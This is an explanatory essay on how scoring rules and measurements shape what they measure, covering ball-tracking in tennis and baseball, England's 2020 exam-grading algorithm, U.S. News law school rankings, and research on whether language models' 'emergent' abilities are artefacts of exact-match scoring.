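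Hawk-Eye's makers reported its average error as 3.6 mm but did not say how the errors were distributed. Collins and Evans calculated that if the errors followed a bell curve, the standard deviation would be about 4.5 mm (1.25 × 3.6), so one reading in 20 would be out by more than about 9 mm and one in 100 by more than 11.7 mm. The International Tennis Federation told them that its accuracy test allowed a system to report a ball as 2 mm in when it was 4 mm out. Collins and Evans also doubted that anyone could define the edge of a painted line on grass, or of a furry ball, to the nearest millimetre.

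Collins and Evans objected mainly to the graphic, which shows a solid ball beside a perfectly sharp line. Viewers easily mistake it for a recording, but it is calculated from imperfect data. The pair wanted broadcasters to draw a circle of uncertainty around the ball or state how confident the system was.

Baseball's animation has the same fault. One fan told Wang and colleagues that the graphic could "see a single seam clip the zone". League officials have said that the median error is 0.17 inches and that 99% of readings are within 0.48 inches. Yet J.T. Realmuto, the Philadelphia catcher, says that umpires hate losing a call by less than a tenth of an inch, which is smaller than the median error. If the errors follow a bell curve and pitches near the edge are equally likely to fall on either side of it, about 30 to 35% of the pitches that the system places a tenth of an inch outside the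 zone actually touched it. The estimate depends on which of the league's two figures is used to set the width of the curve.

The usual reply is that a game needs a final ruling. A margin of error would still leave hard cases. If the system overturned only calls that were wrong by more than half an inch, players would argue about pitches that missed by 0.49 and 0.51 inches. Collins and Evans give an example from cricket that supports this reply. The bowler tries to hit three upright sticks that have two small pieces of wood, called bails, balanced on top. Occasionally the ball brushes the sticks but the bails stay on, and the batter is not out. Players call this bad luck and don't say the bails are inaccurate, because a falling bail is what counts as hitting the wicket.

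This justifies making the machine's reading final but not hiding its error, since people can accept a ruling while knowing how uncertain it is. A margin of error also determines who decides the doubtful cases. When ball-tracking in cricket gives a result within a recognised margin, the umpire's original decision stands. Collins and Evans later argued that cricket uses Hawk-Eye well and tennis uses it badly, in a paper summarised on Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate* page. MLB lets the machine decide the doubtful cases, which is defensible if the aim is to get as many calls right as possible. An umpire judging a pitch that missed by a tenth of an inch is probably close to guessing, while the machine would still be right about two times in three.

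Collins and Evans recommended that automated officiating systems reduce only the random errors of human officials and copy the consistent ones, so that the game changes as little as possible. MLB did something similar when it moved the zone to the middle of the plate so that certain curveballs would still be called balls. It did not follow their advice to attach a level of confidence to each decision.

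### What umpires did once players could appeal

Professional tennis introduced Hawk-Eye challenges in 2006, but the system had already recorded where balls landed at some earlier tournaments. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) used those records to compare officials' calls in 109 matches without challenges and 589 with them. When a ball landed up to 20 mm outside the line, officials wrongly called it "in" about 25% of the time without challenges, and 8.6 percentage points more often with them. When a ball landed up to 20 mm inside the line, they wrongly called it "out" 4.1 points less often with challenges. Their overall error rate within 100 mm of the line fell by 1.1 points, which could be chance.

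Officials made different mistakes, but not clearly fewer. A likely reason is that a wrong "out" call stops the rally. If Hawk-Eye then shows that the ball was in, the umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, which starts another argument. A wrong "in" call is easier to correct. Within a match, officials also tended to avoid repeating whichever mistake Hawk-Eye had just shown, especially after a wrong "out".

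But tournaments did not adopt the system at random. When Almog and colleagues looked only at tournaments they had observed both with and without challenges, the combined shift fell from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

For baseball, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to 2026. They first had to remove an artefact. Until 2025 the league's data gave each pitch's position at the front of the plate, and in 2026 they gave it at the middle. A pitch drops on its way across, so a direct comparison could have made umpires appear to change when only the place of measurement had. The researchers used each pitch's speed and acceleration to recalculate the older positions, and measured every season against the same reference zone. They then modelled the chance of a strike call near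 each edge as

P(strike) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + α)/σ))

Here d is how many inches inside the edge the ball passed, with negative values for pitches outside. The umpire's own boundary is α inches outside the edge, so if α is 0.5, a pitch half an inch outside has an even chance of being called a strike. σ measures how gradually the calls change from ball to strike, so a smaller σ means a more consistent umpire.

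In 2026 the boundary of the strike zone that umpires called moved towards the automated zone more than the trend of the previous eleven seasons predicted. Their consistency mostly followed its existing trend. After the machine overturned a call, the umpire adjusted later calls near that edge, but the adjustment did not reliably last into the next game. Lee and colleagues are cautious about the cause because the new zone and the threat of public correction arrived together and applied to every umpire at once. Umpires may have been avoiding embarrassment or learning a new definition.

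Some of the change may have come before challenges began in 2026. FanSided (2026), a network of fan sites, reports that called strikes just off the edge of the zone fell from 2.3% of all pitches in 2022 to 1.6% in 2025, and attributes this to umpires anticipating the new system. The drop could have other causes, such as the league's grading of umpires, which has relied on cameras since 2001.

Walks also rose, from 3.16 to 3.36 per team per game, the highest rate in a full season since 2009, as KSL's *The fast get faster* reports. The overturned calls are an unlikely explanation because, on balance, they helped the pitching side. By the Los Angeles Times's breakdown, batters turned about 2,300 strikes into balls, while catchers and pitchers turned about 3,350 balls into strikes. Batters may have won their challenges at more decisive moments, and pitchers, who threw harder than ever in 2026,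 may have been wilder. But a tighter zone in the umpires' unchallenged calls, which vastly outnumber the challenges, fits the rise well, and would mean the machine had most of its effect on pitches it never ruled on.

### Grades for exams nobody sat

MLB's rule works partly because every ruling refers to a pitch that somebody threw. In August 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, tried to produce A-level results by rule without any exams. The government had cancelled that summer's A-levels, which decide most university places, because of Covid-19. Schools sent Ofqual a grade for each pupil and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. Except in small classes, Ofqual's algorithm used the ranking and ignored the teachers' grades. It set a spread of grades for each school, based mainly on the school's results over the previous three years and its pupils' earlier exam results, and assigned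 the grades in order of rank.

Pupils received their results on 13 August. Nearly 40% of the grades were lower than the ones their teachers had submitted. After four days of protest, the government abandoned the algorithm and gave pupils their teacher's grade wherever it was higher.

Ofqual had as much authority over grades as MLB has over strikes, and its algorithm kept national results close to those of earlier years. But a strong pupil at a school with few top grades could miss out on one because of how previous pupils there had done. The grade was supposed to represent what the pupil would have achieved in an exam, and nobody could check that because there was no exam script to mark. Teachers' grades couldn't be checked either and were considerably more generous, but pupils could at least see them as a judgement of their own work.

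MLB adjusted its zone for years in response to players and umpires, and a batter can have a disputed call checked within seconds. Most pupils, by contrast, first learned how the algorithm had affected them when they opened their results.

### The three questions

Another good tracking system should put the pitch within a fraction of an inch of the same place. The call is less robust because it also depends on how the league defines the zone. The pitch in the table went from strike to ball and back to strike as the league changed its settings, and a curveball can be a strike at the front of the plate and a ball at the middle.

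A reading can be wrong about the pitch's position, but nobody on the field can prove it. Proof would require a second, more accurate set of cameras, like the high-speed ones that the tennis authorities use for testing. The batter sees the pitch only for a moment, and the animation doesn't show how large the error might be. Even a proven error would change the call only if the league agreed to reopen it. The definition of the zone can't be wrong in the same way, because the league sets it, though players did persuade the league to change it.

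Measuring a pitch doesn't move it, since the ball has already crossed the plate, but it seems to affect later calls, as umpires adjust their boundaries, and perhaps later pitches. Houston's manager, Joe Espada, said that the system had made batters more selective and forced pitchers to throw into the zone more aggressively. If he is right, some of the pitches the cameras tracked in 2026 would have gone somewhere else without the system.

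## Law school rankings

Major League Baseball can decide what counts as a strike in its own game, but the American magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has no such authority over law schools. Yet since 1990 its annual ranking has affected whom they admit, who gets their scholarships and how secure their deans feel in their jobs. No rule made the ranking official, but people began to act on it, and the schools changed in response.

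### From weights to ranks

U.S. News collects figures on every accredited US law school. It asks academics, and separately lawyers and judges, to rate the schools from 1 to 5. It also uses new students' undergraduate grades and Law School Admission Test (LSAT) scores, the share of graduates with jobs, and resources such as the number of students per teacher. It works out how far each school is above or below average on each input, multiplies each difference by a weight and adds up the results.

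In the early 2000s, the reputation surveys counted for 40% of a school's total, selectivity in admissions for 25%, jobs for 20% and resources for 15%, according to *Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006). U.S. News gave the school with the highest total a score of 100 and scored every other school as a percentage of that total. In the paper's example, Yale has 22 points and Alabama 10.4, so Alabama scores 100 × 10.4/22, or 47.3. U.S. News numbered the top 50 schools by rank and listed the other 130 or so alphabetically within three tiers.

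U.S. News chose the weights in its law school ranking, including 0.75% for the number of books in the library. Jeffrey Stake, a law professor at Indiana University, built a website where students could choose their own weights, and small changes rearranged the list considerably. But Klein and Hamilton found in 1998 that the median LSAT score of a school's new students explained 90% of the differences in rank. Both findings can be true, because changing the weights can move a school several places without changing the broad order.

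Sauder and Lancaster estimated the scores of all the schools and found that they formed a bell curve, with many schools clustered in the middle, where a tiny change in score could move a school several places or into another tier. About 68% of the schools with a numerical rank changed position in a typical year, mostly because of differences too small to mean anything. Readers couldn't see this from the ranks alone, which make 30th and 31st look as far apart as 1st and 2nd.

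### Two mechanisms of reactivity

*Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, examines how law schools responded to the ranking. They interviewed deans, other administrators and faculty, visited schools, and drew on admissions statistics and other records. By 2006 the project included 135 long interviews with people at more than 50 schools. Their later book, *Engines of Anxiety*, drew on more than 200 interviews, according to Higher Ed Dive. The interviews are good evidence of how administrators explained their decisions but weaker evidence of what the ranking caused, since most of these people disliked it and had reason to blame it.

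One of the two mechanisms Espeland and Sauder describe is the self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that becomes true because people act on it, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Academics who answer the survey know only a few of the schools well, so they may rely on last year's ranks. Applicants with high scores choose higher-ranked schools, which raises those schools' median scores. Some universities considered rank when setting their law school's budget. Schools also changed themselves to fit the ranking formula.

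The other mechanism is commensuration, putting unlike things on a common scale. One law school may train working adults to practise in their home town, while another mostly produces corporate lawyers and professors. A ranking reduces that difference to a gap of, say, sixty places. Espeland and Sauder argue that this makes information easier to absorb by removing its context. It also creates relationships, since every school acquires rivals just above and just below it, even if they compete for different students. The theory of heat engines gave a reason for the spacing of Thomson's temperature scale, but no comparable theory explains how much weight a law school ranking should give to library books relative to LSAT scores.

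### One trip round the loop

Sauder and Lancaster used data from 1996 to 2003 and compared each school mainly with itself in other years, so that lasting features such as its location could not explain the results. The University of Wisconsin shows how the loop would work:

1. U.S. News moved Wisconsin from 23rd in 1996 to 43rd in 1997.
2. Applications fell the following year from 1,915 to 1,536, or by 20%, while the average fall among the top 50 schools was 9%.
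3. The number of applicants with LSAT scores above 160 fell from 614 to 444.
4. With fewer strong applicants, a school struggles to keep up the median score of its new class.
5. The median counts in the formula, so a lower one pulls down the school's next rank.

The Wisconsin figures cover only the first three steps. For the rest, Sauder and Lancaster relied on averages across the top 50 schools. Each place gained brought a school nearly 19 more applications. It also raised the share of applicants with scores above 160 by 0.13 percentage points and the share of admitted students who enrolled by 0.18 points. Each extra percentage point in the share of high-scoring applicants improved the school's later rank by about half a place.

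Multiplying these estimates gives an idea of the loop's strength. A school that falls ten places loses about 190 applications and 1.3 points of its high-scoring share, which lowers it by about two-thirds of a place in a later ranking. By this route, the effect fades quickly and is much weaker than the downward spiral that many administrators feared. The calculation leaves out budgets, donations and the surveys, which could add to the effect.

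The evidence is mixed on whether a law school's rank affects how survey respondents later rate it. Richard Schmalbeck found in 2001 that a school's fall in rank did not lower its reputation score the next year. But Stake and Alexeev, in *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?*, used data bought from the magazine and found that its rankings influenced the academics and lawyers who answered the surveys, as well as applicants. These "echo effects" were clearest for lower-ranked schools, which is plausible because respondents probably know least about them. The study found no evidence that employers responded to changes in rank.

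### Managing the inputs

One dean told the researchers that it would be stupid not to do what the ranking favoured if a lower rank meant getting weaker students. In 2002, the acting president of the Association of American Law Schools listed some of the methods schools used. They encouraged people with little chance of admission to apply, so that they could reject them and look more selective. They kept the first-year class small and added students from other schools later. They briefly hired their own unemployed graduates to improve their employment figures. Deans also described moving scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high scores. According to Higher Ed Dive, *Engines of Anxiety* links the emphasis on the LSAT to lower enrolment of Black and Latino students.

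Goodhart's law and Campbell's law both describe this behaviour. Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, argued in 1976 that the more people base decisions on a social indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor.

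Goodhart's law fits the temporary jobs that schools gave their own graduates. A high employment rate used to suggest that employers wanted a school's graduates, but it no longer did once the school could hire them itself. Campbell's law also covers cases in which the figure stays accurate. A school that attracts high-scoring students with scholarships has a higher median score, and poorer applicants get less help. Deans said some careers offices moved from advising students to maximizing the employment rate.

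### How a formula comes to look neutral

In 2003, 178 of 186 law school deans signed a letter warning people who registered for the LSAT about the rankings, but the rankings remained influential.

The historian Theodore Porter offers part of an explanation in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). Experts tend to adopt fixed rules when they face suspicious outsiders, because a rule seems to leave no room for favouritism, whereas experts whom the public trusts can rely on their own judgement. In one of Porter's cases, the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways, further standardised its cost-benefit calculations as rival agencies and other opponents attacked its projects. The rules made its decisions easier to defend, though not necessarily more correct.

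A magazine editor who declared Michigan the ninth-best law school would have to justify that opinion. If a formula ranks Michigan ninth, anyone who runs it on the same data will get the same result. This consistency makes the ranking reliable, but people can easily mistake reliability for validity.

The ranking still depends on the editors' judgement, but that judgement is now in the choice of weights and definitions, where fewer people look for it. Spivey Consulting's *How does U.S. News actually rank law schools?* explains that outsiders can't reproduce the ranking exactly because U.S. News publishes the weights but not every calculation. TaxProf Blog, which covers legal education, notes that the magazine does not reveal how much credit it gives to each of 45 types of job. Newspapers and university trustees usually see only a school's final rank.

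Outsiders then come to rely on the number, and each person's reliance gives others a reason to do the same. The legal journalist David Lat chose Yale some 30 years ago because it was the highest-ranked school that had admitted him. Lat (2026), in *Stanford Ends Yale's Reign As The #1 Law School*, points out that law firm partners and judges consider the rankings when they hire. An applicant who thinks the formula is arbitrary therefore still has a reason to prefer the higher-ranked school, which helps explain why criticism of the method has had so little effect. Some people may overestimate how much others rely on the rankings, though, since Stake and Alexeev found no response from employers.

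### What applicants gained

In 1990 U.S. News complained that it was easier to compare compact-disc players than professional schools, and that some educators liked it that way. Applicants had relied on a few guidebooks, advisers and people they knew, which favoured those with the right connections. One of the few deans who supported the rankings said that deans used to be able to "pontificate" about their programmes, and that figures made it harder to fool anyone. Muller (2023) observes in *Law School Rankings and Federal Policies Regarding Disclosure About Affordability* that greater scrutiny of higher education has led schools to disclose more.

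Some of the schools' responses to the rankings were probably improvements. If a school teaches its students better and more of them pass the bar exam, the test for a licence to practise law, it has helped them, whatever its motive. But it could also raise its pass rate by rejecting applicants who look likely to fail, and the formula would score both methods the same way.

The law professor Russell Korobkin argued in 1998 that a ranking's accuracy hardly matters, because the ranking is useful for giving the best students and the best employers a common place to find each other. This explains well why a shared list persists. But almost any stable list would serve that purpose, so the explanation gives no reason to think that higher-ranked schools teach law better.

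### The boycott and the new formula

On 16 November 2022 Yale, which had come first in every U.S. News ranking, announced that it would stop taking part. Heather Gerken, the law school's dean, objected in *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report Rankings* (2022) that 20% of the ranking depended on students' grades and test scores, which pushed schools to spend scholarship money on high scorers. She also complained that U.S. News "effectively classified" as unemployed the many graduates whose public service work Yale funded. Harvard, Berkeley, Georgetown, Columbia and Stanford soon followed, and eventually more than 60 schools joined. New America (2022), a Washington think tank, published a commentary that found it strange for Yale to denounce a ranking that put it first.

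Gerken's complaint about fellowships shows how hard it is to fix a ranking formula. It is sensible to give less credit for jobs that a school funds itself, since a school could otherwise raise its rank by hiring its own unemployed graduates. But a Yale fellowship looks much the same as one of those jobs in a table of job types.

U.S. News replied on 2 January 2023 with a letter, which Spivey Consulting's *Official U.S. News Statement on Law School Rankings Methodology Changes* (2023) reproduces. U.S. News would rank all schools, whether or not they cooperated, from data that the American Bar Association (ABA) already required them to publish. It would also give full credit to long-term, full-time fellowships that made use of a law degree. TaxProf Blog's *Methodology Changes in the New 2024 U.S. News Law School Rankings* (2023) compares the new weights with the old ones, and Above the Law's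 *End of an Era* (2026) lists the same new weights for the latest edition.

| Input | 2022 | 2023 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates in jobs | 18% | 33% |
| Bar exam results | 3% | 25% |
| Graduates' debt | 5% | none |
| Reputation surveys | 40% | 25% |
| Admission scores and grades | 20% | 9% |
| Acceptance rate | 1% | 1% |
| Spending and financial aid | 10% | none |
| Student-staff ratios | 3% | 7% |

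Suppose school A is one unit above average on reputation, admissions and resources, and average on jobs, bar results and debt. School B is 1.2 units better than average on jobs, bar results and debt, and average on everything else. Under the old weights, A scores 0.40 + 0.21 + 0.13 = 0.74 and B scores 0.26 × 1.2 = 0.31. Under the new weights, A scores 0.42 and B scores 0.70, so B now ranks above A although neither school has changed.

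The Volokh Conspiracy's *The US News T14 Is Dead* (2026) reports that the same 14 schools filled the top 14 places from 1990 to 2022, with three tiny exceptions. That stability broke down once U.S. News cut the weight of reputation in its formula, and law professor Stuart Benjamin, who wrote the piece, treats the rankings before and after the change as separate regimes. Texas A&M, which had already been climbing, jumped from 46th to 29th in a single year. The breakdown suggests that the earlier stability did not simply reflect the schools' quality, and that the old formula must have helped to keep them in the top 14.

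The survey of academics has hardly reflected the changes in overall rank. In TaxProf Blog's *2026-27 U.S. News Law School Peer Reputation Rankings and Overall Rankings* (2026), the old top 14 still lead on reputation, with UCLA tied with the last of them. Berkeley is joint 5th for reputation but joint 16th overall, and Georgetown is joint 11th for reputation but joint 18th overall. This supports Schmalbeck's finding that reputations don't quickly follow ranks. It doesn't show where the reputations came from, since respondents had seen the same 14 schools at the top for more than thirty years.

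In April 2026 Stanford took first place alone, and Yale fell to joint second with Chicago. Eric Brooks of U.S. News told The Stanford Daily that the formula had not changed and that Yale's employment outcomes were slightly lower than before (*Stanford Law and GSB claim top spots in U.S. News rankings*, 2026). By Lat's figures, 98.4% of Stanford's 199 graduates in 2024 were in full-time, long-term jobs or further study, against 96.2% of Yale's 215. Yale would have closed that gap with five more graduates in such positions. Stanford also gains because U.S. News gives more credit for passing a harder bar exam, and most Stanford graduates take California's, which has a lower pass rate than New York's.

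Withdrawing no longer removes a school from the list. Some schools have returned, and 157 of almost 200 responded to U.S. News for the 2026 edition, according to FindLaw. The boycott won a better rule on fellowships and pushed the magazine towards public data. The rankings no longer count spending per student, which schools could easily manipulate and outsiders couldn't check.

### The three questions

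A few schools, such as Yale and Stanford, have stayed near the top under both formulas. Lower down, the order depends heavily on the weights. Credit Slips' *Law School Rankings* (2022) describes a ranking based only on which school applicants chose among those that had admitted them. It resembled the U.S. News list at the top but differed greatly further down. Outside the very top, the researchers could not rule out that applicants liked neighbouring schools equally. The applicants had probably seen the U.S. News list, so the agreement at the top is not independent confirmation of that list.

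The inputs to the rankings can be wrong, but anyone can now check most of them against the ABA's data. *The Silly U.S. News Law School Rankings* (Tobin, 2024) notes that people can also use the same data to build a ranking with their own weights. Nobody can check a school's rank this way, because there is no agreed measure of a good law school to compare it with. When Berkeley dropped three places in 2026, its dean said that nothing about the school had changed. That may well be true, but U.S. News could lower the school's rank without showing that the school had changed.

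Law schools would have been different without the ranking. U.S. News ranks every accredited school, so researchers have no unranked schools to compare them with, and the best evidence is how individual schools changed when their rank did. Without the ranking, Wisconsin would probably have kept more of its strong applicants in the year after its rank fell, and more scholarships across the country would have gone to students who needed them. Yale would very likely still have been famous. The ranking probably affected schools in the crowded middle most, where the differences it reported were smallest to begin with.

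## Sudden jumps in AI ability that depend on the scoring rule

A ranking formula can turn a tiny difference between two law schools into a gap of several places. Scoring rules can similarly make steady improvement in AI systems look like a sudden jump.

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers make models larger by adding parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and usually use more computation too. As models grow, their average prediction error, called the loss, falls along a smooth curve that researchers can forecast quite well. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues argued that many specific abilities don't follow such a curve. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extending the trend from smaller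 models would not have predicted it.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, as one example. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes, and then the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA made a similar jump at 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without the suggested redesign. The claim that abilities emerge suddenly mattered to people who work on AI safety because, if useful abilities can appear without warning, dangerous ones might too.

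### How exact-match scoring bends a curve

Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that strict scoring might hide gradual gains. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed this idea into a testable explanation.

Under exact-match scoring, an answer earns a mark only if every token is right. If the right answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right independently with probability p, its chance of earning the mark is p¹⁰.

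| Accuracy per token | Tokens right out of ten | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |

Raising a model's per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 gets it two more tokens right in every ten, but its exact-match score on ten-token answers barely changes. An increase from 0.8 to 0.95 adds only one and a half correct tokens in every ten, yet raises the score from 0.11 to 0.60. On a test of 100 questions, models with per-token accuracies of 0.5 and 0.6 would most likely score zero and appear to have no ability.

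Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to the size of the model. If the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N, with a constant c and a negative exponent α, then for an answer of L tokens:

loss = (N/c)^α

p = e^(−loss)

exact-match score ≈ p^L = e^(−L × loss)

The paper acknowledges that the tokens in an answer are not really independent, but treating them as independent reproduces the published curves fairly well. The last line contains no break. The score stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply, which looks like a jump when only a few sizes are plotted.

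Multiple-choice tests score each answer as right or wrong, so a model choosing between two options gets no marks if it gives the right one a probability of 49%, and full marks at 51%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises gradually with model size but the test records only whether it has passed a cut-off. Averaging over many questions should smooth out the jump, since different questions would pass the cut-off at different model sizes. The average jumps sharply only if many questions pass it at about the same size.

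### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the four GPT-3 models then available to the public on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact match, the models seemed to suddenly gain the ability to produce longer answers. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, the improvement was steady. They also generated more test questions and found that the smaller models scored above chance even under exact match, which the earlier test had been too short to show.

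Next they surveyed BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests with 39 preferred metrics. Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, had compiled a list of emergent abilities by hand. The ones from BIG-Bench appeared under only four of the 39 metrics, and over 92% of them appeared under two, exact match and multiple-choice grade. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if most of the tests use those two metrics, most findings of any kind will appear under them. In a more direct test, the researchers took tasks on which LaMDA seemed to jump under multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities for the options are from the truth.

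The researchers also produced jumps on purpose in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cut-off, some cut-offs made the ability to rebuild images seem to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed the same effect when they got credit only for classifying a whole set of characters correctly.

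The vision experiments show that a scoring rule is enough to produce a jump, but not how many of the reported jumps came about that way. In the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. The public account was stronger, with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, quoting Schaeffer as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

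### What a user counts as success

Wei replied the same year, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but it is no more useful, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

The case for exact match gets stronger as tasks get longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts from the same formula, in which a model that succeeds at each step with probability p finishes t steps with probability p^t. A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and at 99.9% it has an even chance of finishing 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point per step therefore lets the user hand over tasks ten times as long. Real models don't follow the formula exactly, since their accuracy changes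 over a long task and they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

Wei also objected that smooth measures had not helped anyone to predict when a jump would come. The formula above seems to make this prediction possible, but it needs the loss on the particular task, which can behave differently from the average loss on general text. Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed each question through the calculation that turns probabilities into marks. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the only alternative 0.01, with the rest spread over tokens that aren't among the choices. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05, so it gets the question wrong even though the probability of the right answer has doubled.

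In ARC Challenge, a set of exam questions, the raw log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with the amount of training computation for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers compared the right answer with the other options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the link further. The Brier score, which is continuous, did not restore the link. This contradicts part of the 2023 paper's message, because a continuous measure was not enough to make progress predictable.

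### Jumps under smoother measures

Some jumps remain when the scoring is smooth. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and plotted their results against loss instead of size. On four of twelve tests, the models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, whatever their size. Two of those four tests used four-option exam questions, and on these the probability that the models gave to the right option also began to rise only at that point.

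Du and colleagues argue that the earlier improvement in the Brier score was not progress on the task. A lower Brier score is better, and a model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that puts 70% on a wrong option and 10% on each of the others scores 0.9² + 0.7² + 2 × 0.1² = 1.32. It can improve from 1.32 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement in the 2023 tests may have come from this effect.

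Since 2025, research has shifted from scoring rules to differences between training runs. Researchers usually train one model at each size, and every run starts from random parameter values. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of different starting points on additions of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit ones. At many sizes, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. A researcher with one run per size could therefore have plotted either a gradual slope or a sudden jump by chance. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. Runs still fell into two clusters when scored with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule did not create the difference between runs that had learned the skill and runs that hadn't.

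*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when an ability suddenly appears. The researchers gave simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence, to the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies throughout training. The probability of the right next token stayed tiny and then shot up between one saved copy and the next. At the same point, the model's attention, which determines which earlier tokens feed into a prediction, changed from an almost even spread to a pattern that suited the task. When the researchers imposed the later attention patterns on the earlier copy, it gained most of the ability. This seems to be the best evidence for real jumps, because it identifies a cause as well as showing a sudden rise. But the largest of these models had 410 million parameters,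 and the largest GPT-3 had more than 400 times as many.

A smooth curve can also hide sudden jumps. If a model learns 1,000 small skills, each one suddenly but at a different time, its average score will rise almost evenly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues that this happens throughout training and that a single loss figure conceals it. This might also explain a finding in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) that tasks on which finished models seem to jump improve steadily when researchers track the models during training.

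The dispute is still open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the suddenness of emergent abilities is contested as soon as it introduces them. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests asking whether a jump survives a change of metric, test questions and prompt, and whether anyone has found a mechanism for it. The Pythia results do well on metric and mechanism. For GPT-3's arithmetic, changing the metric is enough to remove the jump.

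### Whether cheaper models catch up

The scoring rule can also determine whether weaker models seem to be gaining on stronger ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a leading developer, whose spending on computation grows exponentially, with one on a fixed budget, which benefits only from better chips and methods. The paper proves that on any score with a maximum, the gap eventually closes, because both developers approach the same ceiling. On a score without a maximum, under mild conditions, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than log log C, where C is the amount of computation. Such growth is extremely slow, so the leader stays ahead on most scores without a maximum.

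Their illustration uses data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task a model can complete half of the time, judged by how long the task takes a person. They assume this length doubles every seven months for the leader, and that the fixed-budget model follows the same path at 0.55 times the speed. The figures below follow from their constants and are not a forecast.

| Years after GPT-4's release | Task length, leader | Task length, fixed budget | Success on a one-hour task, leader | Success on a one-hour task, fixed budget |
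|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 8 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92.4% |

Between the two rows, the gap in task length grows from about 10 hours to nearly 1,300, while the gap in success rate shrinks from 33 percentage points to about 7. Both comparisons come from the same trend.

Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use these models. One checks the work every few hours and wants it to be right, and will eventually notice little difference between the expensive model and the cheap one. The other wants the model to work unsupervised for as long as possible, and will always notice a difference. The same distinction matters to governments that restrict exports of advanced chips. If the ability they worry about has a ceiling, the restrictions only delay a rival, but without a ceiling they could preserve a lead indefinitely.

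### Artefact and choice

The smaller GPT-3 models' zero scores were an artefact of a short test, since they scored above zero on a longer one. A steep exact-match curve alone does not show a sudden change inside a model, because the curve would be steep even if accuracy per token rose evenly. The exact size at which an ability appears also depends partly on which models people happened to train.

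Counting only fully correct answers, known as exact match, is a decision about what should count as success, like setting the top edge of the strike zone. No measurement could show it to be false, but people can argue about which purposes it suits. Someone deciding whether to trust a model with the accounts should look at exact match. Someone predicting what the next model will do should also look at accuracy per token and at more than one training run.

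### The three questions

Changing the scoring rule often keeps the models in the same order but changes the gaps between their scores. The largest GPT-3 model scores better than the smaller ones under both exact match and edit distance, but the jump appears only under exact match. Thomson's two temperature scales likewise put temperatures in the same order but spaced them differently.

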